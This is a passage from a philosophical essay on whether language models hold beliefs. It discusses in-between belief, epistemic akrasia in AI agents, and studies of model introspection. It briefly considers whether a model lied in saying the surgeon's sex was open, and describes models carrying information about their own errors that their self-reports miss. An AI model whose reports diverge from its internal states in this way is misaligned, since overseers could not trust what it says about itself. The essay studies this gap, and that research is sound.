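Elga and Rayo's approach partly avoids these questions, because their list doesn't require separate parts of the mind. But a list with a row for every task would only repeat what we observed. Like the separate stores that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, fragments need independent evidence. If we propose a fragment based on the surgeon model's stories and letters, it should also predict which changing room the model sends the surgeon to.

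We also have to rule out the possibility that one state produces both answers, as Smolin and Wilder think may sometimes happen in weaker models. Suppose the surgeon model has an internal confidence of 0.8 that the surgeon is a man. If 0.6 is enough for it to write the surgeon as a man in a story, but it needs 0.95 to say so in an answer, it will behave just like a model with two fragments. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by raising the confidence to 0.97. If there is only one state, the model's answer should also change to "yes".

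Darrell Rowbottom similarly proposes that a person like Juliet shifts between beliefs as her situation changes. Schwitzgebel asks what she would then believe while mowing the lawn and thinking about something unrelated. The same question arises about a trained model that nobody is using, unless we attribute beliefs only to single conversations. Schwitzgebel also points out that Juliet may have both attitudes at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. A model could similarly write, "The text doesn't give the surgeon's sex, so his wife may know more."

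### Neither quite believing nor failing to believe

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing that the races are equal and not believing it, so neither description is quite right. He compares her to his computer, which is nearly always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful description of the computer has to include when it crashes.

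He argues that other theories of belief also allow for such cases. A state may play only part of the functional role of a belief, and a representation may be only partly integrated with the rest of a person's thinking. Dennett and Davidson allow for another kind of unclear case, in which two incompatible interpretations fit someone's behaviour equally well and there may be no fact about which is correct.

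Being in between believing and not believing is different from being unsure. If Juliet had a credence of 0.5 that the races are equal, we would expect her to hesitate both in debates and in class, but she is confident in both places, in opposite directions. A model that was unsure of a surgeon's sex would write "he" less often and avoid plots that depend on the surgeon's sex.

A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's blog post *two roles for belief attribution* (2017) found it strange that Juliet could defend equality so vehemently if only one "half-baked state" lay behind her words and actions. Two complete states seem to explain her better. Schwitzgebel can reply that his verdict is about her overall dispositions, not the number or strength of the states inside her. Those dispositions could be mixed even if two powerful mechanisms were pulling her in opposite directions. This answers the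 objection but also shows how little the verdict explains. "In between" fairly describes the surgeon model, but researchers would still want to know whether one state or two produced its answers.

The verdict also leaves it unclear whether the model lied when it said that the surgeon's sex was open. If it only in-between believes that the surgeon is a man, its answer is neither clearly a lie nor clearly a frank statement of its view. Schwitzgebel would probably accept this. We have the same difficulty in judging Juliet, who means what she says but doesn't live by it.

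### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

Juliet's two attitudes contradict each other, so it is hard to attribute both to her. The conflict is sharper when a model keeps a conclusion while judging that it isn't justified in holding it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an AI agent that reads the code of a software library and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A very reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to any mistake. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent accepts it and still believes that the function is vulnerable.

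Philosophers call this condition epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one isn't justified in believing it. Both beliefs can be true, because one is about the library and the other is about the agent's reasons. We can therefore attribute both to the agent without dividing it into fragments, if each state functions as a belief.

According to Agolli, if the agent believes that the function is vulnerable, it uses this as a premise without adding "if I'm right", and acts on it. An agent with only a working hypothesis would draw conclusions from it provisionally, to decide what to check next. Agolli adds that if the agent judges its conclusion unjustified, that judgement should affect how it qualifies its report, whether it asks for verification, and what it says when someone asks whether the vulnerability is established.

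Two conflicting outputs from two prompts are not enough to show that a model's default and reflection conflict. A model may write "the function can be exploited" in reply to one request and "my analysis does not justify that conclusion" in reply to another simply because the requests differ. It can also assert something without believing it or report a criticism without accepting it. The 80 pronouns and 99 denials in the original surgeon case have this weakness, and they also come from separate conversations. A better candidate for a real conflict would be a model that, within one conversation, clears the female suspect because the surgeon is a man, admits that nothing in the story supports this, and continues to rely on it.

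Agolli proposes a test that borrows an idea from neuropsychology. If one patient loses the ability to read but not to recognise faces, and another loses the ability to recognise faces but not to read, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The corresponding test for an AI agent, a double dissociation, has two halves:

| What researchers change | What they hold fixed | What should change | What should stay the same |
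|---|---|---|---|
| An internal signal, such as the agent's confidence | The warning and the evaluator's record | Whether the agent keeps its conclusion | Its judgement of whether the conclusion is justified |
| The evaluator's record | The internal signal | Its judgement of whether the conclusion is justified | Whether it keeps the conclusion when the signal is strong |

Researchers could first weaken the surgeon model's internal representation of the surgeon as a man. The model should stop relying on that conclusion in the plot but give the same answer about whether the story supports it. They could then leave the representation alone and tell the model that a reviewer who objects to such assumptions is usually wrong. The model should now change its answer without changing the plot.

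If both halves succeeded, we would have good evidence of two states with separate grounds, and the explanation based on a single confidence on two scales would fail. A sceptic could still say that the states are outputs of two processes, and that neither is an attitude of the whole agent. Agolli thinks his advice about designing such systems would survive this objection, but the claim that the system is akratic would not. To answer the sceptic, we would also have to show that each state has the wider role of a belief or a judgement.

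### A thousand warned conclusions

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should give up a conclusion it judges unjustified. Some hold that a credible warning against the conclusion removes the agent's justification for it, even if the warning is mistaken. Michael Titelbaum thinks that when the warning is misleading, the agent should instead give up the judgement that the conclusion is unjustified. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others hold that the agent may be justified in both the conclusion and that judgement.

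Lasonen-Aarnio nevertheless offers a practical reason to heed warnings. If warnings are usually right, and people can't tell which ones are mistaken, they will do better by heeding warnings in general than by ignoring them. Agolli argues that this reason can fail for an artificial agent that uses information its self-assessment lacks when it decides to keep a conclusion.

His example has 1,000 conclusions, each with a warning that the reasoning behind it was defective. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in the other 100, where the reasoning was sound. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, and an agent that keeps them all scores 100 − 900 = −800.

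Now suppose that the agent has an internal signal, which is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones and scores +50. More generally, if a share π of the warned conclusions is well-founded, keeping a good one earns v and keeping a bad one costs w, then relying on the signal beats always giving way when

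P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (1 − π)w / (πv).

Here the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the signal is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely in well-founded cases, so it is good enough.

The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has some information of its own from an imperfect check of the reasoning. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and otherwise rejects it:

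| Internal signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

A self-assessment that is very reliable overall can be worse than chance in the cases where it changes the outcome. Here, the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. If it can veto conclusions, it changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In those cases, the veto removes 57 good conclusions and 44 bad ones. That leaves 38 good conclusions and 1 bad one, so the score (good minus bad) falls from 50 to 37.

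The result depends heavily on the invented figures, as Agolli acknowledges. If keeping a bad conclusion loses two points and the self-assessment's verdicts stay the same, the agent scores 95 − 90 = 5 without the veto and 38 − 2 = 36 with it. The veto becomes the better policy once a bad conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times what a good one gains (57/44). In security work, where a false alarm might do little harm and a missed vulnerability a lot, the agent could do better without the veto.

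Even where the veto does harm, the self-assessment helps the agent decide what to check. Suppose reports are scored in the same way, and a check that deducts 0.2 points would catch every ill-founded report. Checking raises the average score per report from 0.13 to 0.36 for the 101 disputed conclusions and lowers it from 0.95 to 0.77 for the 39 approved ones. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions but checks them before reporting them, which is a reasonable way to act on a judgement without giving up the belief.

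No study has shown that a current system fits this example. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model's confidence affects whether it keeps an answer when challenged, but their study measured whether answers were correct. Agolli's signal has to track whether the reasoning was sound, and sound reasoning from bad information can lead to a false answer. Studies also haven't shown that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

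Even if a system did fit, the reliability of its signal wouldn't be what made the conclusion a belief. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The self-assessment is more accurate, but the conclusion can still be the agent's belief if the agent reasons from it and acts on it. Similarly, a gambler may believe that a six is due even though his habit of placing small bets suits the real odds much better. If the surgeon default predicted real surgeons' sex better than the model's considered answers, we would have a reason to consult it, but we would still have to ask what role it plays before calling it a belief.

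### What models can report about themselves

Agolli's example requires a model that contains information about its own mistakes and uses it, but can't draw on it when judging itself. There is fairly good evidence that models contain such information. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers from the activations at the words that gave the answer. They compared the probes with several other methods, including asking the model whether its answer was true. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

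For Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small open model, the probe scored 0.85 on a set of trivia questions, and the model's verdict on its own answers scored at most 0.74. The gap was much larger on WinoBias, which is closer to the surgeon case. Each sentence mentions people in two occupations, and the model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to, sometimes against the stereotype. The probe scored 0.92, but the model's verdict scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

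The probe had an advantage because Orgad and colleagues trained it on answers already marked right or wrong. It might also have learned that sentences that go against a stereotype tend to produce mistakes, without detecting any representation of the correct answer. Probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another, which suggests they hadn't found a general signal of correctness. The results show that Mistral contained information that was missing from its answers, but not that it used that information.

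Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking about it. In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference while the model answered a question about injected thoughts. The model reported an unexpected thought related to shouting before it had written anything it could have inferred this from. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. Newer models have since replaced both.

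He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text. It must also have registered that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. If the surgeon model wrote "he" and then said "I assumed the surgeon was a man", that report could easily fail the third condition, because anyone could infer the same from the pronoun.

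Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a way around this. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model said it was an accident. But when he added a representation of bread to the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intended, so its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. Researchers could insert "she" or "he" into the surgeon story and ask the model whether it meant that word. If the model said "she" was unintended more often than "he", even though the text supported neither, its answer might depend on the default.

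Other studies test whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn by observing it. Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, although, as Agolli notes, only on simple tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training or in what they find easy to learn, so one can predict itself better without looking inward. When that study had models judge sentences, for instance on their grammar, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

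Newer studies disagree about whether models can introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels based on their own internal states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did equally well. It also found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a new set of tests that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed.

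The results may be mixed partly because the answer depends on how researchers ask. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The finished model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a later layer. A probe could find the altered sentence fairly often even in an untrained network, so locating a change may require little self-knowledge.

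Training can also improve such reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes how small models learned from examples to locate changes to their own activations. A model may therefore fail to report a default because it lacks practice, and even a model that reports its defaults may have learned to report only that kind of state. For the surgeon model, the most useful check would be to strengthen or weaken its representation of the surgeon as a man before it writes anything, and then ask whether it is assuming anything about the surgeon's sex. If its pronouns changed but its answer didn't, the answer would not be reporting the default.
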